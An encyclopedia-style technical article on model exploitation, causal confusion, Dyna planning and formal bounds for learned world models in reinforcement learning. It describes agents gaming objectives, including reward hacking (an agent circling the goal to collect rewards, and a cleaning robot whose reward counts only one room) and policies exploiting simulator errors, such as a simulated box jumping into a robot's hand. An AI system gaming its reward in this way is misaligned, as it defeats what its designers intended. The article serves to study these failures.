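# Model exploitation and causal confusion in learned world models and Dyna-style planning

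## Learned world models, imitation, and the two ways they fail

Model exploitation and causal confusion are two ways that machine-learning agents trained on recorded experience can fail. Model exploitation occurs when an agent practises inside a learned simulation of its environment, called a world model, and settles on behaviour that scores well only because the simulation is wrong. Causal confusion occurs when an agent learns by copying an expert and relies on signals that accompany the expert's actions without causing them.

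*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates model exploitation with two routes through a maze, both with the same start and goal. One follows the corridors and takes seven steps. The other takes three, because the world model lets the agent pass through a wall. An agent that practises in this model will learn the three-step route and walk into the wall in the real maze.

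The usual example of causal confusion is learning to drive a car. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two neural networks trained on recordings of a human driver. The first network receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images without the dashboard. The first network learns to brake only when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. When it drives by itself, however, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing triggers the braking, and it drives worse than the second network despite having more information.

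### The basic terms, in a small maze

The maze is a grid. The agent's square is the state, and a move north, south, east or west is an action. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In the maze, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The reward r(s, a) is a number the agent receives at each step, say 1 for the move that reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

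These parts, with a distribution d₀ over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, form a Markov decision process, (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give this standard definition in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and reinforcement learning aims to find a policy π with the highest expected return, written J(π).

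With γ = 0.9, the corridor route earns its reward on the seventh move, for a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The route through the wall returns 0.9², or 0.81, in the faulty model but nothing in the real maze. The wall route is therefore better than the corridor route in the model but worse in the real maze, which is known as a value inversion. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the objective reaches. This effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

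### Learning a model, practising in it, and copying an expert

Engineers usually train a world model by supervised learning on recorded transitions (s, a, s′), adjusting its parameters to maximise the average log-probability it assigns to the recorded next states. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) uses a common variant in which the network predicts the change in state, and training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states. World models that work from camera images often compress each image into a short vector first and predict the next vector. In every version, the loss is computed only on recorded transitions. If no recorded agent pushed against a particular wall, omitting that wall from the model does not increase the loss.

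The agent then practises on rollouts, the sequences of states and actions that the model generates when the policy acts in it. In the basic procedure, the agent runs its current policy in the real environment, adds the results to the dataset, refits the model, improves the policy on generated rollouts until the predicted return stops rising, and repeats. Dyna-style training, named after Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of the early 1990s, updates the agent on both real and generated experience. Other systems plan by searching the model for a good sequence of actions each time they act, and a plan can exploit a model just as a policy can. Using a model is attractive because it can reduce the amount of real experience the agent needs. Kurutach and colleagues matched the best model-free methods on simulated locomotion tasks with about a hundredth of the real experience. In offline reinforcement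 learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect new experience to correct the model.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from observations, using example pairs of the two. It needs neither a reward nor a world model. Some of the observed variables influenced the expert, while others, called nuisance variables, only correlate with what the expert did, such as the brake light. Training to reduce prediction error on the expert's data cannot distinguish a cause from a nuisance variable that predicts the expert's actions equally well.

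### Distribution shift

Supervised learning guarantees a low average error on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. An agent breaks this condition because its actions determine which states it encounters next.

Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on a clone's errors from 2011 work by Stéphane Ross and others. Suppose a clone errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visited, and an episode lasts H steps. The best general bound on the expected number of errors then grows as H²ε, because any step may take the clone to unfamiliar states, where ε no longer applies and it may keep making errors for the rest of the episode. If an expert also labels the states that the clone itself reaches, and the clone learns those to the same accuracy, the bound improves to Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, ignoring a constant factor, the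 two bounds are 10 errors and 0.1. Many clones do far better than the worst case, and de Haan and colleagues grant that careful engineering has made plain behavioural cloning work on several practical problems. They argue that a clone that relies on nuisance variables is especially vulnerable, because its own actions break the correlation it depends on.

World models have the same problem. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) split the gap between predicted and real returns into the model's error on new data from the old policy and the shift that occurs when the updated policy reaches states the old one did not. They trained a model on one policy's data, then measured its error as they continued to improve the policy. The error grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

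*Deep SPI* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a constructed example. The policy that collected the data almost never takes a certain action in certain states, so the model's average accuracy hardly depends on its predictions for that action. The best policy under the model always takes that action, which leads somewhere worse in the real environment.

A cloned policy drifts into unfamiliar states as a side effect of its mistakes, whereas an optimiser searches for high predicted returns, and some of the highest predictions are wrong. Kurutach and colleagues observe that policy optimisation steers towards areas where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate, and that the usual remedies for overfitting, regularisation and cross-validation, are therefore not enough. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025)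 describes a similar problem in planning, where the search proposes action sequences unlike any in the training data and small errors then accumulate with each predicted step.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this selection of errors. They used DINO-WM, a publicly released world model, on a task in which the agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner refined its candidate action sequences over 30 rounds. In round 10, when two candidates differed in predicted cost, about 85% of that difference remained when both were executed in the simulator. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error. The share of problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In one failed plan, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but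 the agent ended on the wrong side of the wall.

There had been no sign of this in the model's validation loss, which is its error on recorded data held back from training. The same problem occurs with cloned policies. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving comparison in which a network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). In simulated driving, the network given the path covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions. Low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence of performance in the states that an optimised or cloned policy will reach.

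### Reward hacking and ordinary model error

Reward hacking is the failure most similar to model exploitation. In reward hacking, the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted, even though the model of the environment may be perfect. If the maze gave a reward for each step taken near the goal, an agent might circle the goal forever. It would do the same in the real maze and collect exactly the return it expected, whereas an agent that exploits its model gets less than it expected. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer, Abel and colleagues, 2026) defines both failures as value inversions, between two reward functions for reward hacking and between two transition models for model exploitation.

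The distinction matters when people try to correct the agent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out in *RENEW* that someone asked which of two maze rollouts does the task better may well pick the one that goes through the wall, because it is faster, and so reinforce the error. The same person may reject that rollout if asked which is more realistic. The two kinds of error are harder to separate when the system also learns its reward. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, where accumulated prediction errors can produce a false signal that the task has succeeded. A policy trained on that signal will learn to produce it, and both the predicted motion and the predicted reward are then wrong.

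Ordinary model error is a wrong prediction, whether or not any policy benefits from it. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks and catalogued its mistakes. When shown an unfamiliar maze, the model could reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. The mistake was present before the model had predicted a single step. Such an error becomes exploitation only when optimisation favours a policy because of it. The sign of exploitation is that predicted return rises with further optimisation while real return falls. Poor real performance alone does not show exploitation, since the policy may have failed for another reason.

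Hansen and Wang argue that these errors are fundamentally a data coverage problem. That fits much of the evidence but not all. Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the two-room task to wrong position labels in the training data, and more data with the same error would not have helped. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one, so the model learned to underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent.

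### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

Researchers recognized model exploitation before it had that name. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, noted that the simplest way to use a learned model is to plan as if it were correct, and looked for a safer way. ("Exploiting" in the title refers to the designer's use of uncertainty estimates.) Researchers called the problem "model bias" when a method relied on a model as if it were accurate, and "compounding error" when small mistakes grew from step to step.

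The word "exploit" spread with deep neural networks. In 2018 Kurutach and colleagues wrote that learned policies exploit regions with too little data, and they explicitly linked this to earlier discussions of model bias. The same year, in a section of *World Models* headed "Cheating the World Model", Ha and Schmidhuber warned that their model would be "exploitable by the controller", the part of the agent that chooses actions. By 2019 Janner and colleagues were using "model exploitation" as a set phrase, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defined it in 2026. "Causal confusion" dates from a 2019 paper by de Haan and colleagues, who mostly call it "causal misidentification".

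### Kinds of evidence

Research on the two failures uses very different kinds of evidence. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, value inversions are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof does not show that a given training run will find an inversion, or that the inversion will be large enough to matter.

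A demonstration shows that a failure happens in a particular system, but not how common it is or what caused it. Identifying the cause requires a diagnostic experiment, which changes the suspected cause and holds everything else fixed. Tian and colleagues retrained their two-room model on corrected position labels, and the planner's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82. The same retraining on the original labels reached only 0.42, on a smaller set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the corrected labels rather than the extra training.

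*RENEW* repairs a world model using comparisons between pairs of predicted transitions. In a 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program with access to the true maze made the comparisons, standing in for human judges. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not whether an agent trained in the repaired model still exploited errors in it.

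Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to grasp and lift a box entirely inside a world model. Early policies exploited errors in the model, such as a lifting pose that made the simulated box jump into the robot's hand, or a hand that could pull the box from a distance. In each of seven rounds, the team ran the policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the recordings. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, against 7 of 10 for a policy that copied demonstrations. Ten attempts each are too few for that difference to mean much, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the retraining from that of the rest of the method.

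## Sutton's Dyna and its early experiments with wrong models

Amigo and colleagues' alternation between practice in a world model and real trials goes back to 1990. That year, Richard Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented results for Dyna, a family of designs that learn a model of the environment, plan with it and act, all in one loop. To test how Dyna agents handled a wrong model, Sutton let them learn a maze, moved the barriers, and measured how well they adapted. They adapted much better when a path had closed than when one had opened.

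### The algorithm

The version in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) repeats five steps:

1. The agent observes the current state and acts.
2. It observes the reward and the next state.
3. It applies a reinforcement-learning update to this real experience.
4. It updates the world model with the same experience.
5. It then does the following K times: pick a hypothetical state and action, use the model to predict the reward and next state, and apply the learning update to the result.

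Dyna does not depend on a particular learning method. One choice is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. This is its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When a move from s leads to s′ and earns reward r, the agent adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

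The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the new estimate, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate.

Dyna uses the same update formula whether s′ and r came from the environment or from the model. One recorded transition can therefore support many updates, which is why Dyna needs so little real experience. But as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, if the model stores a wrong transition, the agent may reinforce a wrong value many times.

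Planning in Dyna is therefore more learning, done on one imagined move at a time. The agent never compares whole sequences of actions. Sutton called this "relaxation planning", a long series of searches, each usually one move deep, that eventually gives the same result as a deep search. The agent stores the results in the table, so it can act at once by looking up the best entry. Later algorithms often imagine several moves in a row, but Levine and colleagues observe that the short rollouts Janner and colleagues start from recorded states still resemble Dyna.

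Step 5 does not specify which states and actions to imagine, a choice known as search control. In the 1990 experiments the choice was random, which is inefficient at first. After one successful trip through a maze, only the move into the goal has a value above zero, so most imagined moves lead from one zero-value square to another and change nothing. Later methods such as prioritised sweeping work backwards from states whose values have just changed. Search control also affects which model errors matter, because a wrong transition that the agent never imagines cannot distort its values through planning.

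### What the design assumes

Dyna treats every task as maximising reward, and it needs a model that mimics a single step of the environment. Sutton took his guarantees from dynamic programming, a set of methods for computing the best behaviour from a complete model. According to the theory, if the agent keeps its values in a table with one entry for each case, the values converge and the resulting policy is optimal. Sutton (1991) adds in *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* that this holds however much search the task requires.

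However, planning is only guaranteed to converge on the best behaviour "given the action model", as Sutton put it in 1991. If the model contains a door that does not exist, further planning only fits the agent's values more closely to a world with that door. Model exploitation can thus occur even when the planner works as intended.

Sutton acknowledged several limits of his experiments. The states and actions were few enough to store in tables, and the agent could explore all of them. The agent always knew where it was, search control was random, and every task ended at a goal. He considered these limits of the results, not of the architecture. He was more cautious about large tasks, where tables are impractical and Dyna has to rely on supervised learning, whose capabilities he called "a significant limitation of the approach".

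Moving away from tables also changes the kind of error to expect. In a small deterministic world, a table can be a perfect model, as *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) notes, because it records what followed each action in each state. Such a table is wrong only where the agent has no experience or where the world has since changed, and Sutton's experiments tested only these errors. A neural network also fills in transitions that no agent has ever observed, so it can predict a door where there has never been one.

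### A maze that stays the same

The first experiment measured how much planning helps when the maze stays the same. The maze was a 6-by-9 grid with some barriers. Moves and rewards worked as in the small maze described earlier, except that reaching the goal returned the agent to the start. The agent knew none of this beforehand.

Sutton used a design called Dyna-AHC, named after the adaptive heuristic critic, a learning method he had developed earlier with colleagues. The method keeps two tables, where Q-learning keeps one. The first stores the value of each state under the current policy, and the second stores the agent's tendency to take each action in each state. The agent strengthens its tendency to make a move that turns out better than expected from the state's value, and weakens it if the move turns out worse. In *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based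 on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) called a design of this type Dyna-PI, after the policy iteration method it is based on.

Sutton compared agents that made 0, 10 and 100 imagined moves for each real one, averaging the results over 100 runs. All three learned to reach the goal in far fewer steps, but the two that planned learned much sooner. With 100 imagined moves, the agent had generally found the optimal path by its fourth trip.

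The policies halfway through the second trip show why. The agent that did not plan had learned only the last move before the goal, because each trip added one move to its policy. The agent with 100 imagined moves had also learned just one move on its first trip, but halfway through the second, planning had already extended its policy back from the goal across much of the maze. Planning saves real experience but not computation, since each real move comes with 100 extra updates.

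### Closing a path and opening a better one

Sutton compared Dyna-AHC with two agents that used Q-learning on the changing mazes. Dyna-Q− always took the action with the highest value in its table. Dyna-Q+ did the same, but its updates included an exploration bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. Each agent made 10 imagined moves per real move, and Sutton averaged the results over 50 runs.

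In the blocking experiment, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short path. Sutton then closed it and opened a longer one for the remaining 2,000 steps. In the shortcut experiment, only a long path existed for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter one and left the long path open.

| Agent | After the short path closed | After the shortcut opened |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-AHC | Earned almost no further reward | Kept to the long path |
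| Dyna-Q− | Found the longer path after about 800 steps | Kept to the long path |
| Dyna-Q+ | Found the longer path after about 800 steps | Found the shortcut |

After the short path closed, the model was optimistic because it still contained a route that no longer worked. Following that route took the agent to the new barrier, where it could discover the mistake. After the shortcut opened, the model was pessimistic because it lacked the new route. The long path still worked as predicted, so Dyna-Q− met no error that would lead it to try another route.

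Dyna-AHC was an exception because it failed to recover even from the optimistic error. Sutton does not explain this, but the most likely reason is that Dyna-AHC draws its imagined actions from the same policy that it uses in the real maze. By step 1,000 that policy strongly favoured the closed path, so the agent may have kept practising moves towards the barrier instead of unlearning them, even after its model was corrected.

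The exploration bonus depends on n(s, a), the number of time steps since the agent last tried action a in state s in the real environment. Dyna-Q+ adds c√n(s, a) to the reward in each update, where c is a small constant. An action becomes more attractive the longer the agent neglects it, though at a slowing rate. The agent can also simulate actions it has never tried, for which the model initially predicts zero reward and no change of state. Planning then carries the bonus backwards from square to square, so the agent may cross the whole maze to test a distant wall.

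With the bonus, the agent wastes some of its moves checking things that have not changed. Dyna-Q+ learned the original long path faster than the other two agents, but it earned reward at a slightly lower rate over the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut experiment. Sutton concluded that Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q− in an unchanging environment, and suggested adding a learning process that adjusts the size of the bonus to how much the environment varies.

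These demonstrations use two small mazes, each with a single change, and the figure of 800 steps would differ in another maze. The difference between closing a path and opening one is more general, because it follows from how the agent collects its data.

### An invented door and a missing door

Suppose the real route from start to goal takes three moves. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, this route is worth 0.81. But the model contains a door beside the start that leads directly to the goal, so moving through it is worth 1. For simplicity, let β = 1, so that each update replaces the old value entirely.

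The agent tries the door, hits a wall, and stays at the start with no reward. The move's new value is 0.9 times the best value available at the start, which is still the door's own value of 1. The result is 0.9, so the door still looks better than the real route. But the agent has also corrected its model, which now predicts that the move leaves it at the start. The next imagined update of the move gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the one after it gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The value then stays at 0.729, which is the value of taking the real route after one wasted move. One collision and two imagined updates have removed the error. Without planning, the agent would have had to hit the wall again to correct the value. If it had planned without first correcting the model, every imagined update of the move would have reset the value to 1.

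Now suppose the door is real but the model has a wall there. In the agent's table, the move through the door has a value of 0.729 and the long route has 0.81, so the agent takes the long route and receives exactly what it expected. It loses 0.19 on every trip, but nothing it observes contradicts the model, and each imagined update leaves the value of the door move at 0.729.

Occasional random moves may expose the mistake. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time, with four actions available, will try the door on about one visit in 40. A shortcut further from the usual path is much harder to find this way. If reaching it takes four moves in a row that the policy would not choose, the chance of making them all is about one in 2.6 million.

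The exploration bonus is more dependable because it in effect turns a pessimistic error into an optimistic one, which the agent can then test. The agent will try the supposed wall once the bonus exceeds 0.081, the difference between 0.81 and 0.729. With c = 0.001, that takes about 6,600 steps, or 2,200 trips, ignoring the much smaller bonuses on the moves it makes often. Making c ten times larger shortens the wait about a hundredfold because of the square root. If the wall is real, though, the agent will keep returning to it at the same intervals and waste a move each time.

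Pessimistic errors still cause problems for Dyna-Q. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers tasks in which a move that is unsafe at first becomes safe later. At every step, its algorithm plans N steps ahead using a temporary copy of the agent's main table, which leaves the original unchanged, and carries out only the first move. If N is too small, the agent can circle forever, so the algorithm occasionally makes random moves to break such loops.

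### The same asymmetry in statistics

The asymmetry appears wherever a learner's estimates decide what it samples next. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies it as the "hot stove effect". People who overrate a restaurant go back and learn that they were wrong, while people who underrate it stay away and keep their low opinion. Denrell proves that the bias arises even if the learner only samples an option less after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. In one example, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero.

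Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result for a choice among several options. Suppose two options each give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The learner samples each once, then takes a third sample from whichever did better, choosing the first option if they tie. By their formula, the expected average for both options is 0.4375, although the true value is 0.5. A lucky first result makes another sample more likely, and that sample tends to bring the average back down. After an unlucky first result, the option may not be sampled again, so its average stays too low.

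More data do not always correct a learner's errors. In simulations with three options over 500 rounds, Nie and colleagues found that a learner that always chose the option with the highest average so far kept underestimating the best one. A learner that favoured less-sampled options soon estimated the best one correctly, though it could still underestimate the others. The bonus in Dyna-Q+ serves much the same purpose as that preference. These results concern noisy payoffs rather than world models, so they do not predict how often a planner will miss a shortcut, but they do show that the problem does not depend on mazes or tables.

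### When the agent cannot check

So an agent that can act in the real environment tends to discover its optimistic errors, but only after at least one bad attempt. In a maze, a bad attempt wastes a move, but on a physical robot it could cause a collision. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent fits the model once and then repeats step 5, without ever acting or observing a real result.

The invented door now keeps its value of 1 however long training lasts. If the policy runs in the real maze without further learning, the agent walks into the wall on every step and earns nothing, whereas the real route would earn 0.81. A missing door also goes uncorrected offline, but it still lowers the return by only 0.19, so the optimistic error does far more damage in this example.

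*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes model errors as particularly severe in offline learning. Many offline methods therefore penalize the agent for visiting states where the model is likely to be wrong. Dyna-Q+ does the opposite, giving the agent a bonus for going where its knowledge is out of date. The bonus makes sense when the agent can learn from what it finds, but an offline agent should avoid uncertain states because it can't collect new data to correct its model.

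Agents without a world model also lose the chance to correct their errors when they train offline. A neural network that estimates Q(s, a) must extrapolate to actions that never occur in the data, and some of its estimates are too high. An online agent chooses those actions more often, collects data on them and corrects the error, as *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains. Offline, the Q-learning update passes the inflated values on to other states. Raising the values of similar actions can then raise the original overestimate further. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also identifies the lack of new actions and rewards to correct the estimate as an obstacle.

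Sutton's changing-maze agents received a real observation after every 10 imagined moves. Amigo and colleagues' policy received real observations only at the end of each round, and until then nothing could correct the model it trained against. Many systems fall between these two cases. The longer an agent goes without real observations, the more it can optimise against the same model errors before it can discover them.

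## What can be proved about exploiting an imperfect model

An agent that relies on its model alone will tend to overestimate its own performance, even if the model's errors are random and favour no policy. Suppose 100 policies would all earn a real return of 50, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. Figures in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) imply that the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the agent expects a return of about 62.5 on average but gets 50.

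Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Searching over more policies makes it worse, though slowly. With a million policies instead of 100, the largest error averages about 4.9 standard deviations, and the agent expects about 74.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options, in units of the standard deviation of the estimates. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 if the options are equally good, by 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and by 0.21 if they are 2 apart. An agent loses something by its choice only when an error makes a worse policy look like the best one. If the policies are equally good, the chosen one still falls short of its estimate on average, but the agent could not have done better.

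Policies evaluated in the same world model share its errors. Every policy that uses an invented door, for example, benefits from the same mistake. The figure of 2.5 standard deviations assumes independent errors, so it does not carry over. Shared errors also defeat an obvious safeguard, choosing a policy with one model and scoring it with a second model trained on separate data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that this safeguard can fail even when both models are accurate on average and the data come from random trials.

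In one of their constructions, an outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment, peaks just short of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero. If the maximum dose is 1 and the outcome peaks at 1 when the dose is 0.99, a straight line fitted to unlimited data on random doses has a mean squared error of only about 0.003. But the line keeps rising, so its highest prediction is 0.995 at a dose of 1, where the real outcome is 0. A second line fitted to fresh data will be the same, so checking the prediction against it will not reveal the mistake.

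Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to American cities, in a setting where no assignment could raise expected employment. Models trained on the simulated records still predicted gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching, which evaluate their policies in the same way, report gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that this method could have produced those gains even if no real improvement was possible, though it does not prove that they are false.

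### From one-step errors to returns

These examples involve single decisions. In a world model, each prediction feeds into the next, so errors can also accumulate over time. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the resulting error in predicted return. If every one-step prediction is nearly right, the predicted return of every policy is nearly right too, but the possible error grows with the square of the effective horizon. The growth is quadratic because each step is a new chance for an error, and each error can affect all the rewards that follow.

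The simulation lemma measures one-step error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If a robot slips 2% of the time and the model predicts 3% but is otherwise correct, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions, let h be the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and suppose that the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the original lemma, which limits the error in any policy's return to γδh². With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 99, which rules out almost no error because returns can't exceed 100.

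Lobel and Parr found that the lemma overcounts. It adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to an impossible 200% after 200 steps. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the model and the real environment still agree. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so about 13% is left after 200 steps, and no more than 87% can be misplaced. This gives a smaller limit on the error:

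h − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For the same numbers, the limit is 49.75, and an example shows that it cannot be lowered. Suppose the agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to a state where it receives no further reward. The real return is 100 and the predicted return is 50.25, so an error of one percentage point in the model roughly halves the predicted return and reaches the limit.

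The limit holds for every policy at once, so it also covers whichever policy an optimiser selects. The model may undervalue the truly best policy by up to the limit and overvalue the selected one by as much, so the agent loses at most twice the limit by optimising in the model. This maximum loss is 1.65 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and 99.5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Bounds that allow for a change of policy

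To apply the simulation lemma, an engineer must know the model's error in its worst state, including states that nobody has recorded. A validation test gives only the average error on states like those in the data. Janner and colleagues therefore derived a bound from the average error and a separate measure of how far the policy has moved:

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − [2γR(m + 2p)/(1 − γ)² + 4Rp/(1 − γ)]

J(π) is the real return of the new policy, Ĵ(π) is its return in the model, γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward. The model error m is the total variation distance between predicted and real outcomes, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits at each time step, and taken at the time step where that average is highest. The policy shift p is the distance between the new policy's action probabilities and the data-collecting policy's, in the state where they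 differ most.

The expression in square brackets is a penalty. Janner and colleagues intended the bound to guarantee steady progress. If the agent improves its predicted return by more than the penalty, its real return improves as well. But with γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a model error of 0.01 and no policy shift, the penalty is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001, or 198. A policy with a perfect predicted return of 100 is then guaranteed a real return of at least −98, which is uninformative because no policy can earn less than 0. The penalty is twice the original lemma's 99 because the proof also allows for negative rewards. A policy shift of 0.01 raises the penalty to 598.

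Shorter rollouts give errors less time to accumulate. In what Janner and colleagues call a branched rollout, the agent starts from a state that the old policy reached in the real environment and follows the new policy in the model for k steps. Dyna's imagined moves are the case k = 1. The penalty becomes:

2R[γᵏ⁺¹p/(1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)p/(1 − γ) + k(m + 2p)/(1 − γ)]

As k grows, the first two terms shrink, because the new policy accounts for more of the return and the old one for less. The third term grows, because the agent spends longer in a faulty model. Lengthening a rollout from k steps to k + 1 cuts the first two terms by γᵏph in total and raises the third by (m + 2p)h, which is always more, so the penalty is lowest at k = 0. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound, read literally, implies it is best not to use the model at all.

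The problem comes from the 2p in the third term, a worst-case allowance for how much less accurate the model might become as the policy moves away from the data. Janner and colleagues proposed instead using the rate at which they had measured the model's error increasing. This replaces m + 2p with an estimate m′, equal to m plus p times that rate. An extra step then lowers the penalty as long as γᵏp is greater than m′.

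Suppose that m is 0.002, p is 0.02 and the measured rate is 0.4, so that m′ is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is lowest for rollouts of 69 steps, at about 338. With no model it is 400, so the revised bound gives a reason to use the model. But both penalties are far above the highest possible return, so the bound gives no useful guarantee about the result. It also depends on a rate measured on policies that ordinary training produced, and another policy might raise the model's error faster. In practice, Janner and colleagues used much shorter rollouts, of 1 to 25 steps, in their algorithm MBPO (model-based policy optimisation).

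### When two models rank policies differently

An agent can choose well with badly wrong predictions, provided that they put the policies in the right order. A model that overrates every policy by 30 still identifies the best one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by order instead of size. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given task and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

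J(π) > J(π′) under T, and J(π′) > J(π) under T′.

Usually T is the real environment and T′ is the learned model. The definition sets aside trivial models, which give every policy in the set the same return, and pairs of equivalent models, which rank all the policies identically, including ties.

The main result, Corollary 1 in the paper, is that any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable, provided that the policy set contains an open set. This means that the set includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in action probabilities. The result goes beyond the definition of non-equivalence, which can be met merely by two policies that one model ranks equal and the other does not. The proof shows that on such a policy set, even this difference implies that the models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

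The proof of the underlying Theorem 1 compares the gradients of the real and predicted returns. A policy's return is a smooth function of its action probabilities (a ratio of two polynomials), so it has a gradient at each policy, which is the direction of change that raises the return fastest. For example, raising one action probability, x, by 0.01 might add 0.01 to the real return, while changing a second probability, y, has no effect on it. In the model, raising either one by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the predicted return. Raising x by 0.01 and lowering y by 0.02 then raises the real return by 0.01 but lowers the predicted return by 0.01, so the policies before and after the change form a value inversion.

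A change like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. To avoid an inversion, the gradients must point the same way at every policy in the open set where neither is zero. For ratios of polynomials, such agreement in a small region extends to the whole space of policies. The paper proves that the two models must then rank every pair of policies the same way, which makes them equivalent, a case the theorem excludes.

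Corollary 2 shows that some of the inversions involve policies that a sensible training method could produce. The result applies to the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone, to the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose one action with a probability of at least 99% in every state.

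### The relation to reward hacking

This definition is modelled on one for reward functions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would gain more if the robot cleaned those two. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom equally still omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

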